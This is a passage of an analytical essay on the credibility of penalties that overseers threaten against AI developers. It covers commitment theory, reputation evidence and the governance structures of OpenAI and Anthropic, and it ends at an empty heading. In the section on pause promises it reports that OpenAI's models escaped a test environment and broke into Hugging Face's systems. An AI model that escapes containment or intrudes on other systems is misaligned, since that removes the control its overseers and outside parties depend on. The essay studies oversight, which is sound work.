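Schelling saw that many commitments of this kind are weaker than they look. Suppose a house buyer bets a third party $5,000 that the buyer won't pay more than $16,000. The bet is meant to force the seller to accept $16,000. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell for $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. So the bet helps the buyer only if the third party is hard to reach or has little reason to give way.

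The same thing can happen to an overseer who promises to pay a charity 5 if it ever forgives a breach. The overseer would then lose 5 by forgiving and only 3 by removal, so it appears committed to removal. Once a breach has happened, though, the charity gets nothing if removal goes ahead. The overseer can offer the charity 1 to tear up the promise, and both are better off.

Cancelling a commitment must therefore impose a loss that nobody can refund, for example by requiring a long legal process or the persuasion of many people. In the running example, cancelling a removal saves the overseer 3 and the target 10. If the target can't compensate the overseer, cancelling must make the overseer lose more than the 3 it saves. If the target can, cancelling must make the two of them together lose more than the 13 they save. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*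 applies this idea to bargaining. In its model, people can commit themselves only because they lose something by conceding.

A failed use may especially damage a threat that was supposed to be automatic. Schelling warns that a concession can expose an earlier commitment as a fraud and make the other side sceptical of any new one. The concession also shows every later target whom to appeal to for leniency. But an overseer that visibly rules out such appeals doesn't have to rebuild its reputation first, because its character no longer affects the outcome.

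### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who agreed not to object. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), as long as the Foundation holds a special class of shares, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Delaware's conditions include the same powers (Delaware News, 2025). The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model.

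These terms partly resemble Schelling's example of an agent who bears none of the costs. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's.

But everyone else on the Foundation's board also sat on the company's board in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticised the restructuring. OpenAI had promised to have a second Foundation-only director within a year, and it had not named one with about a month left. Directors who serve on both boards would have to halt a release in one role and deal with the lost revenue in the other. The group also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, had any staff of its own.

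The committee has used its power on a small scale. Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model and met no pushback. These delays are closer to the pauses in the previous section than to a removal, but they are mild evidence that the committee would act again.

Cancelling a penalty is easy under this arrangement, because the Foundation has no duty to impose one. Its board can forgive a director or approve a release without anyone else's consent. Giving up the power to penalise is harder. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a charter amendment that would end its sole right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense, and can take disputes under the memorandum to a San Francisco court. The memorandum ends only if both parties agree in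 writing. But the notice requirement does not give California a veto, and the Foundation's board decides whether to give up its special shares.

So the undertakings mostly protect the Foundation's ability to punish and do little to make the Foundation use it. OpenAI's board also had that ability in 2023, when it fired Sam Altman and then reinstated him.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has done more to separate the people who hold the power from those who would lose money by using it. It intends its Long-Term Benefit Trust to be an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing. The Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. In 2023 it could elect only a gradually increasing number (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit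 Trust*, 2023). After the listing in November 2026 it elects four of the seven (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). The trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms, so an angry chief executive can't simply appoint friendlier ones.

The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, though. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes from the filing that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to elect directors willing to do it. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the Trust's four seats was also vacant in early October 2026, which left three directors on each side and the chief executive with the casting vote.

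It is less clear who can overrule the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the Trust's designers, who wrote that a supermajority of stockholders could amend it and called this "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. The charter in force before the listing, loops found, let stockholders convert the Trust's special share into an ordinary one only with the Trust's consent. Any way of overriding the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

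Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. The seven founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the general vote, and employees have a class of stock that votes on certain limited matters. The founders include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board. So the people whom the Trust's directors would most need to deter belong to one of the two groups that could together cancel the penalty.

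To cancel, they would have to persuade the staff. That might be easy if the dispute were about a delayed product and the staff sided with their chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023. It should be much harder if the chief executive had hidden a dangerous test result. The balance may also shift over time. The founders' share lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

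### Promises to pause

AI companies have also promised to stop work if their own tests show that a model has crossed a stated threshold. In its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, OpenAI promises to stop developing a model further once the model reaches "critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cyber operations or AI research. Because the company is both overseer and target, it can cancel this seemingly automatic penalty without negotiating with anyone.

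In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. California can penalise the company for breaking this framework, but Not For Private Gain found that it doesn't include the promise to stop at critical capability. OpenAI can therefore drop that promise without breaking the document that California enforces, although it might still embarrass itself or have to answer to the Foundation's committee.

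The promise came under pressure that summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI paused some training and evaluation as Astra, an unreleased model, approached critical capability in cyber operations. On 18 August it said it would adopt new safeguards and update the framework, and would slow its training in the meantime. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. By September it had rated Astra critical but had not yet added the safeguards for critical models to the framework.

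Not For Private Gain gave OpenAI some credit for slowing down but complained that the company was improvising measures it should have set in advance. OpenAI's defenders could reply that nobody knew in April 2025 which safeguards Astra would need. That is a fair defence of the decision, but it doesn't make the threat a better deterrent. A research team that saw the company set the terms of a pause after it began has reason to argue for easy terms next time.

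On Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but will slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort. This condition keeps Anthropic from losing customers to rivals who carry on during a pause, but it also lets any large rival prevent the pause by refusing to join.

Thresholds also leave room for argument. Schelling notes that a party can escape a commitment by showing that it doesn't apply, and whether a model's capability is "critical" is partly a matter of judgement. OpenAI's older framework assigns that judgement to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which at least stops each product team from making it alone. The newer framework doesn't assign it to the group.

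### When automatic penalties fall on the innocent

If a company managed to make a penalty impossible to cancel, it would sometimes punish people who had done nothing wrong. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in a cartel whose members have agreed to keep production low. Members can see the market price but not each other's output, and the price falls both when somebody cheats and when demand is weak.

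The members can keep the cartel going with a version of the carrot-and-stick plan, in which any price below a set level starts a price war that lasts a fixed number of rounds. If the plan works, nobody cheats, so every price war follows a chance fall in demand. The members can work this out, but they still have to fight, because if they excused low prices, each would gain by cheating.

An overseer who relies on safety tests has much the same difficulty, since a failed test might mean that the developer cut corners or that the test was unreliable. Suppose an automatic rule has a 4% chance each year of punishing a target who has complied. A wrongful removal makes the target lose 10 and the overseer 3, so the expected joint loss from the rule's errors is 0.04 × 13 = 0.52 a year. A breach gains the target 2 but makes the overseer lose 5, a joint loss of 3. The rule therefore reduces their expected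 joint losses only if it prevents a breach in more than 0.52/3, or about 17%, of years.

| | Automatic removal | Automatic pause |
|---|---|---|
| Joint loss from one false alarm | 13 | 3.5 |
| Joint loss per year at a 4% false-alarm rate | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Share of years in which the rule must prevent a breach | 17% | 5% |

If the target would otherwise breach every year, automatic removal is clearly worthwhile. If it would breach only once in ten years, the rule causes more loss than it prevents. An overseer might adopt the rule anyway, because the overseer itself loses only 0.12 a year to false alarms and avoids a loss of 5 whenever the rule prevents a breach. Counting only its own losses, the overseer would want the rule even if it prevented a breach in just 2.4% of years.

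These figures leave out harm to anyone else. If a breach also did 50 of damage to the public, preventing a breach in about 1% of years would be enough to justify the rule. Public harm is the best argument for automatic penalties in AI, and it applies much more to a dangerous release than to a late report.

False alarms also weaken the threat. A target who faces a 4% chance of removal while complying will be deterred only if they expect at least a 24% chance of removal after a breach, compared with 20% if there were no false alarms. At that rate, an innocent chief executive would have about a one in three chance of dismissal over ten years. Good candidates might refuse the job, and those who took it would have less to lose by breaking the rules.

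The table seems to favour a pause, but it assumes that the same test can trigger either penalty. *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010) reproduces a passage from 1992 in which Pearce explains why this assumption may be wrong. A milder punishment has to follow a wider range of results to deter, which makes it harder to tell good behaviour from bad.

Suppose a strict test, which reacts only to overwhelming evidence, catches 25% of breaches and wrongly flags 0.5% of innocent years. If a flag triggers removal, a breach adds 24.5 percentage points to the target's chance of losing 10. That is an expected loss of 2.45, which is enough to make the target comply. The same test wouldn't deter if the penalty were a pause, which takes only 3 from the target, because the expected loss would be about 0.74. A pause needs a looser test, such as one that catches 75% of breaches and wrongly flags 8% of innocent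 years. This combination only just deters, and its false alarms cause an average loss of 0.28 a year, compared with 0.065 for the strict test with removal. Removal leads to smaller losses from false alarms because the overseer almost never has to use it, but this also means the overseer builds up hardly any record of using it successfully.

### Automatic rules and graded discretion

Letting somebody review each alarm is the natural way to protect innocent targets, but it can easily destroy the threat. Suppose the 4% rule works so well that the target breaches in only 1% of years, and the test catches 90% of those breaches. Then about four in five alarms are false. A fair-minded reviewer with no other evidence would let every target off, and targets would soon notice.

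Review helps if it brings in new evidence, such as computer logs or employee testimony. If a reviewer could clear nine out of ten false alarms without excusing any real breaches, the loss from automatic removal would be only 0.052 a year, and preventing a breach in 2% of years would be enough to justify it. The reviewer should decide only whether a breach happened. A reviewer who may also consider whether the company can manage without its chief executive would face the same temptation to forgive as the overseer.

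An enforcement pyramid gives officials much wider discretion than an automatic rule does, including room to respond to unforeseen excuses. It also lets the target bargain at every step. An automatic rule removes most of that bargaining, but it can't allow for an honest mistake, and a developer who knows the threshold can stay just below it.

An overseer can give up the discretion to be lenient and keep the discretion to be harsher, because only the first gives a target hope of forgiveness. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it, which addresses the problem of developers who aim just below a threshold. The California Attorney General's memorandum has no equivalent term to stop the committee from approving a model that exceeds one. Adding such a term would make the threat more credible, but a company that respects every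 threshold would still have less assurance that it can release its model, because the committee could halt the release anyway.

An automatic penalty is most dangerous when the target can't comply or has committed itself first. Schelling points out that two sides that commit to incompatible positions can end up with an outcome neither wanted. A developer might sign contracts to supply hospitals with a model before the regulator's deadline for testing it, hoping that the regulator won't dare to withdraw it. If withdrawal is automatic, the hospitals lose the model anyway. For this reason, and because of false alarms, automatic removal best suits breaches that are easy to verify and very harmful, such as deliberately publishing a dangerous model's weights. It is a poor way to enforce a safety score that might change if the developer reran the test.

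## Do people who saw a threat fail expect it to fail again?

Few overseers have fully committed themselves to carrying out a threat, so a target usually has to guess what they will do. In the 1982 reputation models, a target that has seen an overseer back down expects the overseer to do so again. Press thinks the target should ask whether the overseer can and would remove it now, and that a past failure matters only if its cause remains.

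### A chain store in the laboratory

In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Tingley and Walter, 2011), students at Princeton played the chain-store game for money. One defender in three was committed, which meant they scored more by fighting a challenger than by giving way. The other defenders scored 300 points when a challenger stayed out, 160 for giving way and 70 for fighting. Challengers knew the odds of facing a committed defender but not which kind they faced. They could see how the defender had responded to every earlier challenge. Each defender met four challengers in some sessions and eight in others, and the players went through the whole sequence four times.

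An uncommitted defender therefore gave up 90 points by fighting, and gained an extra 140 points for each later challenger who stayed out. This is close to the 3 to 5 ratio in the running example.

Challengers who had seen a defender back down were significantly more likely to challenge than those who had not. Defenders who gave way to the first challenger scored more in that round but less in later ones. In a separate one-round version of the game, uncommitted defenders fought only 8% of the time, so most of the fighting in the longer games was probably meant to build a reputation rather than done out of a taste for fighting.

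The players didn't follow the model closely, though.

| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| First challengers who entered, four-challenger game | About 36% | More than 80% |
| First challengers who entered, eight-challenger game | None | The great majority |
| Uncommitted defenders who fought the first of eight challengers | All | Fewer than half |
| Uncommitted defenders near the end of either game | Increasingly give way | Kept fighting until the second-to-last round |

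The 36% is the entry rate at which an uncommitted defender does equally well by fighting or giving way, because a 64% chance of saving 140 points is worth the 90 points it loses by fighting. In the running example, the first 18 of 20 targets were deterred when they believed there was a 1% chance that the overseer was committed, but in the laboratory, most first challengers weren't deterred even when they believed the chance was 33%. An overseer with an unused power should probably expect somebody to test it.

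Nearly half the defenders never tried to build a reputation, and several said afterwards that they had always picked the option worth 160 points. Challengers may have guessed that many defenders would think this way. They may also have resented the scoring, which gave a challenger who stayed out 95 points and the defender 300. With practice, defenders fought the first challenger more often, but first challengers hardly changed their behaviour.

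Defenders facing eight challengers fought the first one less often than defenders facing four, by 24 percentage points. Milgrom and Roberts argued that a reputation is worth more to an owner who can use it often, which would suggest the opposite. The result is mildly encouraging for a board that expects to use its power only a few times, although four and eight are not very far apart.

The game resembles a regulator with several licence holders and a public record. But a defender who chose to fight always succeeded, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a court blocks an overseer. The stakes were also tiny. A fight cost the defender about 4.5 cents at the exchange rate Tingley and Walter used, and carried no risk of a staff revolt.

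### A record assigned at random

Outside an experiment, a back-down and later disobedience may have the same cause, as Press's view suggests. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth avoided this problem in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* by inventing a country's record. They asked 1,804 Americans, recruited online in 2014, to read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. They randomly told some that A had stood firm in its past disputes with B and others that it had backed down. They also varied which country was stronger.

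Respondents gave A an 80% chance of standing firm if they had read that it did so before, and a 35% chance if they had read that it backed down. The gap was about the same whether A was stronger than B, weaker than B or equally strong. In a second experiment, with a detailed scenario about the United States and Iran, the figures for Iran were 66% and 32%.

This is a problem for Press's view, because the record made a large difference even when the balance of power was the same. But the first scenario told respondents very little about how much A wanted the territory, and they may have used its record to judge that. The gap also shrank from 45 points to 34 when respondents had more information. A company deciding whether to defy a regulator would know far more than either group, and its lawyers could explain why the last attempt failed, so the regulator's record would probably affect its estimate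 less.

### Sanction threats

Trade sanctions, like removal, hurt whoever imposes them as well as the target. In *Sending a Message*, Peterson studied American sanction threats from 1971 to 2000. A target was less likely to give in if the United States had recently backed down when another country resisted. It was more likely to give in if the United States had recently imposed sanctions on a country that resisted, but the evidence for this was weaker.

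That is roughly the opposite of what Mercer's theory predicts, since adversaries should learn more from firmness than from a retreat.

Bayes' rule can explain the result if targets normally expect the United States to follow through. Suppose a committed government imposes sanctions on 95% of the countries that resist, and an uncommitted one on 60%. Imposing sanctions then multiplies the odds that the government is committed by about 1.6, while backing down divides them by eight.

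Kleinberg (2008), in *Reputations in Economic Coercion*, estimated how much a country's record of carrying out sanctions threats affects the chance that a new threat will work. The study scored each country on how consistently it had carried out earlier threats against targets that resisted. It covered 275 threats, more than half of them American. The target conceded or settled without sanctions in 92 cases, the threatening country imposed sanctions in 98, and it withdrew the threat in the other 85.

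| | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| Average country making a vague threat | 29% |
| Better record of carrying out threats | 38% |
| More dependent on trade with the target | 22% |
| Greater military advantage over the target | 18% |
| Clear threat, other things average | 44% |

Each change in record, trade or military advantage is one standard deviation, a fairly large but not unusual difference. The record matters even after allowing for power and interests. Interests matter too, since threats work less well when sanctions would disrupt more of the threatening country's own trade. The result for military advantage fits poorly with Press's argument. Kleinberg suggests that a strong country may look unwilling to use force if it threatens only sanctions.

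Clear threats worked best. A regulator with a poor record might therefore benefit from stating exactly which conduct will lead to revocation. But some of this effect may be misleading, because governments may state threats more clearly when they intend to act.

Kleinberg's main example of a weak record is the American threat to end China's normal trading status over human rights. Washington debated the threat every year through much of the 1990s and never carried it out. In 1993 a business group estimated that ending the status could eliminate 100,000 American jobs, and in May 1994 President Clinton committed to renewing it unconditionally. China could have predicted the renewal from the record or from American commercial interests. A developer whose model half the country's hospitals use would be in much the same position. If it defied its regulator, the regulator couldn't tell whether it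 was relying on the regulator's record or on the hospitals' dependence on the model.

In these studies, backing down usually meant never imposing the penalty. That is more like a board that keeps warning its chief executive without firing them than one that fires its chief executive and then reverses the decision. The United States also made so many threats that each back-down was only a small part of its record. An overseer that has used its power only once has no long record to soften the effect of a failure.

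### Disputes between states

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used data on 2,332 military incidents between 1816 and 2001. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had recently yielded in a dispute without using force. After allowing for military strength, alliances and how often a country got into disputes, they found that a country that had yielded in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that hadn't yielded for ten years.

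Much of the increase came from the country that had won the concession, but when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo left that country out, the others were still about 60% more likely to issue a challenge. Yielding over territory made a new territorial challenge more than 15 times as likely, while yielding over something else had no clear effect on territorial challenges. If regulators are like states in this respect, a failed attempt to revoke a licence will weaken the next threat of revocation much more than the next threat of a fine.

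Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain objected in War on the Rocks that this study measures the results of disputes, not what other countries believe. Its findings might mean only that countries that are good at winning disputes end up in fewer of them. The objection has some force, since a country might yield because it has just lost an ally and then attract challengers for the same reason. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo still found the effect when they compared each pair of countries with itself over time, which rules out permanent weakness as the explanation but not a recent change such as the loss of an ally. The survey experiments help because they measured belief directly and found that a country's record changed it.

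Pfundstein Chamberlain reports that the United States carried out every threat it made to coerce another state in a crisis between 1945 and 2007. Yet such threats have failed more often than not since the end of the Cold War. This is good evidence that a perfect record of carrying out threats isn't enough to make a new one work. It can't show how backing down affects later threats, because the record includes no cases of it.

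Press examined leaders' private discussions for evidence that they judged an adversary by its reputation. In the 1930s German leaders had watched Britain and France give way several times, and by 1961 American leaders had seen the Soviet Union let an earlier deadline over Berlin pass without acting. Press found that both groups discussed military power and what was at stake, and did not use these retreats to predict what the other side would do next.

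Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that how much past conduct matters depends partly on timing. Before a crisis, a leader has little other than the other side's past conduct to judge it by. Once the crisis begins, troop movements and negotiations provide better information, so past conduct matters less. Press mostly studied leaders who were already in a crisis. If Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo are right, a developer thinking of skipping a safety test would rely heavily on how the regulator handled the last case. After the regulator opened proceedings, the developer could watch how many lawyers it assigned. A threat has to deter the developer before it skips the test, so evidence from leaders already in a crisis may understate how much a failed threat weakens an overseer's later ones.

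Observers may also disagree about whether a threat failed. In 2013 the United States decided not to bomb Syria after the Syrian government used chemical weapons, and critics said this encouraged Russia to invade Ukraine. Fyodor Lukyanov, the editor of a Russian foreign-policy journal, said the two crises had nothing to do with each other. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo point out that Syria agreed to dismantle its chemical weapons, so one could equally say the threat worked.

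The finding that yielding doubles the risk of a challenge excludes countries that fought and lost, because others could take a defeat as a sign of either weakness or resolve. Egypt lost the 1973 war against Israel but gained politically, partly because it had been willing to fight a stronger opponent. A regulator that takes a company to court and loses is in a similar position. The finding therefore applies to an overseer that gives up, but may not apply to one that loses in court.

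### Fines at neighbouring paper mills

Regulated companies resemble AI developers more closely than states do. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills, which had to report their water pollution every month. Between 1988 and 1996, the mills committed 423 violations, and regulators imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000.

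After one additional fine, the statewide violation rate was about 64% lower in the first year and about 27% lower in the second. The fined mill improved hardly more than its neighbours, so almost all of the effect came from what mills in general had learned about the regulator. Making a fine 1% larger reduced violations by only about 0.11%.

The mills reported their own pollution, so some may have responded to a fine by hiding violations. Shimshack and Ward checked whether reports looked different when an inspector was present, and found no sign of hidden violations. A regulator that had recently become stricter may also have been frightening mills in other ways, which is harder to rule out. Press's defenders could say that the mills only learned from the fine what the regulator wanted now, but they would then have to accept that companies learn about a regulator's present interests from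 its past conduct.

Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect, even on the mills that received them. This suggests that the lowest steps of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid may not deter, although a small effect would be hard to detect with only 44 such actions.

Successful enforcement had a large effect at the mills, whereas failures had the clearer effect in Peterson's study of sanctions. This may be because the targets had different expectations. The mills were fined only about once for every 18 violations, so a fine was a surprise. Countries that threatened sanctions usually imposed them when the target resisted, so targets were surprised when a country backed down. If this explanation is right, a failure does the least harm to an overseer whom nobody expected to act, and such an overseer also gains the most from one success.

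Shimshack and Ward estimated the effect of penalties that regulators imposed, not of penalties that courts overturned. A fine also leaves the mill running, and the regulator can impose another soon afterwards, so their results apply better to graded penalties than to removal. The effect was weaker in the second year, so an overseer that uses either power once in ten years can't expect targets to remember a success for long.

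### Whether a new board inherits the old board's record

If a board fires its chief executive and then reverses itself, replacing the directors may restore the threat. That depends on whether the people it is meant to deter blame the directors or the institution.

Renshon and colleagues also varied whether A had the same leader as in the earlier disputes. When the leader had complete control of foreign policy, A's record changed respondents' estimates by 51 percentage points if the leader was the same and by 28 if the leader was new. More than half the effect therefore remained when the country had a new leader. When the leader had very little control, a change of leader reduced the effect by only 16 points. The reductions were smaller in the Iran scenario, at 11 points for a powerful leader and 5 for a weak one.

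These figures give a rough idea of what new directors might achieve. In the Bayesian example, one failure cut the chance that the overseer was committed from 33% to 22%, just below the 25% needed to deter. If new directors undid 45% of that fall, as the first experiment's result for a powerful leader suggests, the chance would recover to about 27% and the threat would work again. If they undid only a seventh, as the result for a weak leader in Iran suggests, the chance would be about 23% and the threat would still fail.

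Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied real disputes and found that a country that had backed down was about as likely to face a new challenge under a new leader as under the leader who had backed down. But leaders don't change at random. A government that falls after a humiliation may leave its successor in a weak position, which could itself invite challenges.

Renshon and colleagues argue that people attach a reputation to whoever has the most influence over the decision. If a dominant chair insisted on taking the chief executive back, replacing the chair should make a new threat much more credible. But if investors forced the board to give way, new directors would face the same investors, so a chief executive would have little reason to expect a different result. On both the reputation view and Press's view, the remedy here is to change whatever caused the failure.

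Frequent changes of personnel may also stop a reputation from forming. *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (Sartori, 2016) presents a model in which a state's conduct in one dispute doesn't affect later challengers if its willingness to fight is very likely to have changed in the meantime. A smaller chance of change gives a state reason to build up a reputation while it can, because it might be weaker later. By the same logic, if a board replaced most of its directors every year, an earlier board's failure or success would have little effect on the current board's reputation.

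New directors may bring reputations of their own. In the experiments in *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, respondents judged leaders with different past decisions. Many decisions at home affected how resolute a leader seemed abroad, and some may have mattered as much as having fought in an earlier international crisis. The paper predicts that a decision will carry over best when its costs resemble those of the later crisis. A director who once dismissed a popular executive elsewhere, and held out while staff resigned, might therefore make a board's threat more credible than one known only for strict views on safety.

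## Do overseers back down because punishing hurts them?

A director who refuses to back down while staff resign accepts a loss that most directors would rather avoid. On the renegotiation view, that preference means a threat of removal isn't credible from the start. One laboratory experiment tests this claim directly, and two recent removals of chief executives suggest what happens when the losses are very large.

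### An experiment on forgiveness

In Cooper and Kühn (2014), *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, 346 students played a game in which the only punishment harsh enough to deter cheating hurt the punisher as much as the cheat. Two players meet twice, and each time both choose a low, medium or high price, which the students saw only as letters. At the first meeting, each earns 60 if both choose high, but if one undercuts with the medium price, that player earns 114 and the other loses 24. At the second meeting, undercutting doesn't pay, and each earns 30 if both choose low, 90 if both choose medium and 120 if both choose high.

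| First meeting | Second meeting | Cheat's total | Victim's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cheats | Both high | 180 | 180 |
| One player undercuts | Both low | 144 | 6 |
| One player undercuts | Both medium | 204 | 66 |
| One player undercuts | Both high (forgiveness) | 234 | 96 |

Cheating is therefore profitable unless the victim responds by choosing the low price, and a victim who does that gives up 90. As in Ray's two-meeting example, renegotiation theory predicts that players who can talk between the meetings will forgive any cheating, and that nobody will therefore cooperate at the first meeting.

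Each student played 20 rounds with a new partner each time, which left little chance to build a reputation. They couldn't communicate in the first ten rounds, and by the tenth only 4% chose the high price at the first meeting. From round 11, the rules on messages differed between groups. The figures below, from Cooper and Kühn's online appendix, show the share of students who chose the high price at the first meeting.

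| What players could send | Round 11 | Round 16 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| A suggested price for the first meeting | 37% | 10% | 4% |
| Suggested prices for both meetings, including a response to cheating | 49% | 20% | 12% |
| Free chat before the first meeting | 70% | 53% | 72% |
| Free chat before each meeting | 82% | 80% | 88% |

Players who could chat before each meeting cooperated more than those who could chat only before the meetings began, although they were expected to cooperate less. Round 16 gives the fairest comparison, because two of the three sessions with chat before each meeting ran out of time before round 20.

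The theory did predict what people would do after someone cheated. When players could talk after the cheating, one of them proposed going back to the high price in 89% of cases, and 64% of those pairs did so. Only 35% of victims punished the cheat by choosing a lower price, compared with 55% when players could talk only at the start. Given the payoffs above, a player who foresaw the punishment would be deterred only if the chance of the low price was at least 60%. Cheating was therefore profitable on average in the group that cheated least.

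Cooper and Kühn attribute this to the victims' rebukes. About 73% of victims told the cheat off, often obscenely. Victims lose nothing by rebuking a cheat, so they aren't tempted to hold back, and most students seem to have disliked the prospect of being rebuked. A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. When players could renegotiate only through preset messages, which left no room for insults, the chance to renegotiate made little difference. In a similar experiment by Andersson and Wengström, the chance to renegotiate reduced cooperation.

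The evidence that rebukes deter is indirect, though. The 56 students who were never rebuked broke only 2% of their agreements to choose the high price, while the other 20 broke 49%. But the students who got rebuked were the ones who cheated, so dividing them this way almost guarantees a large gap. The 20 still broke 52% of their agreements after a rebuke, so it didn't reform them. Rebukes probably helped keep the other 56 honest, and that was enough people for cooperation to survive.

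A successful cheat also gained only about 42 cents. Fear of an angry message might well outweigh that, but it is unlikely to outweigh the profit from launching a product early. Cooper and Kühn add that people in companies may care more about their colleagues than about criticism from outsiders. A chief executive whose staff approve of the breach might care little about the board's disapproval.

### Naming the punishment in advance

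When players could chat only at the start, it was mainly explicit threats that kept them cooperating. Cooperation in that group fell until round 17 and then recovered, as more players learned to threaten to answer cheating with the low price. Players cheated in 10% of cases where someone had made such a threat and in 35% of the others. Receiving a threat lowered the chance of cheating by about 26 percentage points, after allowing for what else the players said. Receiving a promise of good behaviour had no clear effect.

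The players with preset messages could make the same threat, and they threatened punishment even more often. But in 90% of their explicit threats they named the medium price, which leaves a cheat with 204 instead of 180. Those threats did not reduce cheating. An overseer could make the same mistake by announcing a penalty that is easy to impose but that the target can easily bear.

Vague threats worked only when the players could also talk after the first meeting. Cooper and Kühn suggest that the recipients expected a scolding. An overseer's warning that "there will be consequences" may therefore be enough for a target who cares about the overseer's opinion, but other targets need to be told which penalty they face.

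The experiment supports the renegotiation view's first claim, that people often forgive when punishing would hurt them, better than its second, that the prospect of forgiveness destroys cooperation. People often forgave even when they had been cheated and were furious. But cooperation survived because the players had another punishment that barely hurt them to use. Whether the same holds in a dispute over a removal depends on whether the overseer has a similar alternative.

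### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board. The board's statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples.

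Microsoft, the company's largest investor, announced within three days that it would hire Altman and Brockman, and it had jobs for any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. On 21 November Altman and the board agreed that he would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

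Microsoft's job offer mattered because carrying out a threat of mass resignation also hurts the people who make it. Without other jobs to go to, the 700 employees might have been bluffing. The offer meant they would lose very little by leaving, while the board would be left with a company that had almost no staff. Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since they had been about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of around $86 billion.

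The new board's special committee hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate Altman's removal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The board had removed him over a loss of trust, not over concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The directors had moved quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

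WilmerHale also found that the directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. The case is therefore most like the board in the running example that expected to lose 3, found it was losing 9 and stopped. In an October 2025 deposition in *Musk v. Altman*, Sutskever also said that he hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly about the dismissal, and he blamed the rushed process on the board's inexperience.

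The board's lack of preparation was partly due to secrecy. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that the directors kept their plan secret because they thought Altman would do everything he could to stop them if he heard of it. If a board sounds out investors and senior staff first, the chief executive may find out and organise against it. Otherwise, it has to act without knowing who will support it.

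The directors' allies inside the company changed sides. Sutskever had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo making the case against Altman, and he testified that most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who became interim chief executive on 17 November. By 20 November, Sutskever and Murati had both signed the staff's letter. The outside directors still held three of the four remaining board seats, enough to keep Altman out, so a lost vote doesn't explain the reversal.

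The directors also disagreed about how much there was to lose. According to Sutskever, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. A director who believes this is close to being a committed overseer, because the loss that frightens other directors matters little to them compared with the organisation's purpose. But a board acts by agreement, so one committed director can't sustain a removal alone.

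Whether this counts as renegotiation depends partly on who the overseer was. OpenAI as a company plainly gained by taking Altman back, and so did he, but most of the directors who backed down lost their seats. Sutskever had a financial stake in OpenAI, but the outside directors had none, so the loss they avoided was the organisation's, not their own. In return, Altman agreed to an investigation and stayed off the board until it ended in March 2024. This looks more like the bargaining in Miller and Watson's model than simple forgiveness, though one side was in a much stronger position.

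### Nvidia in November 2026

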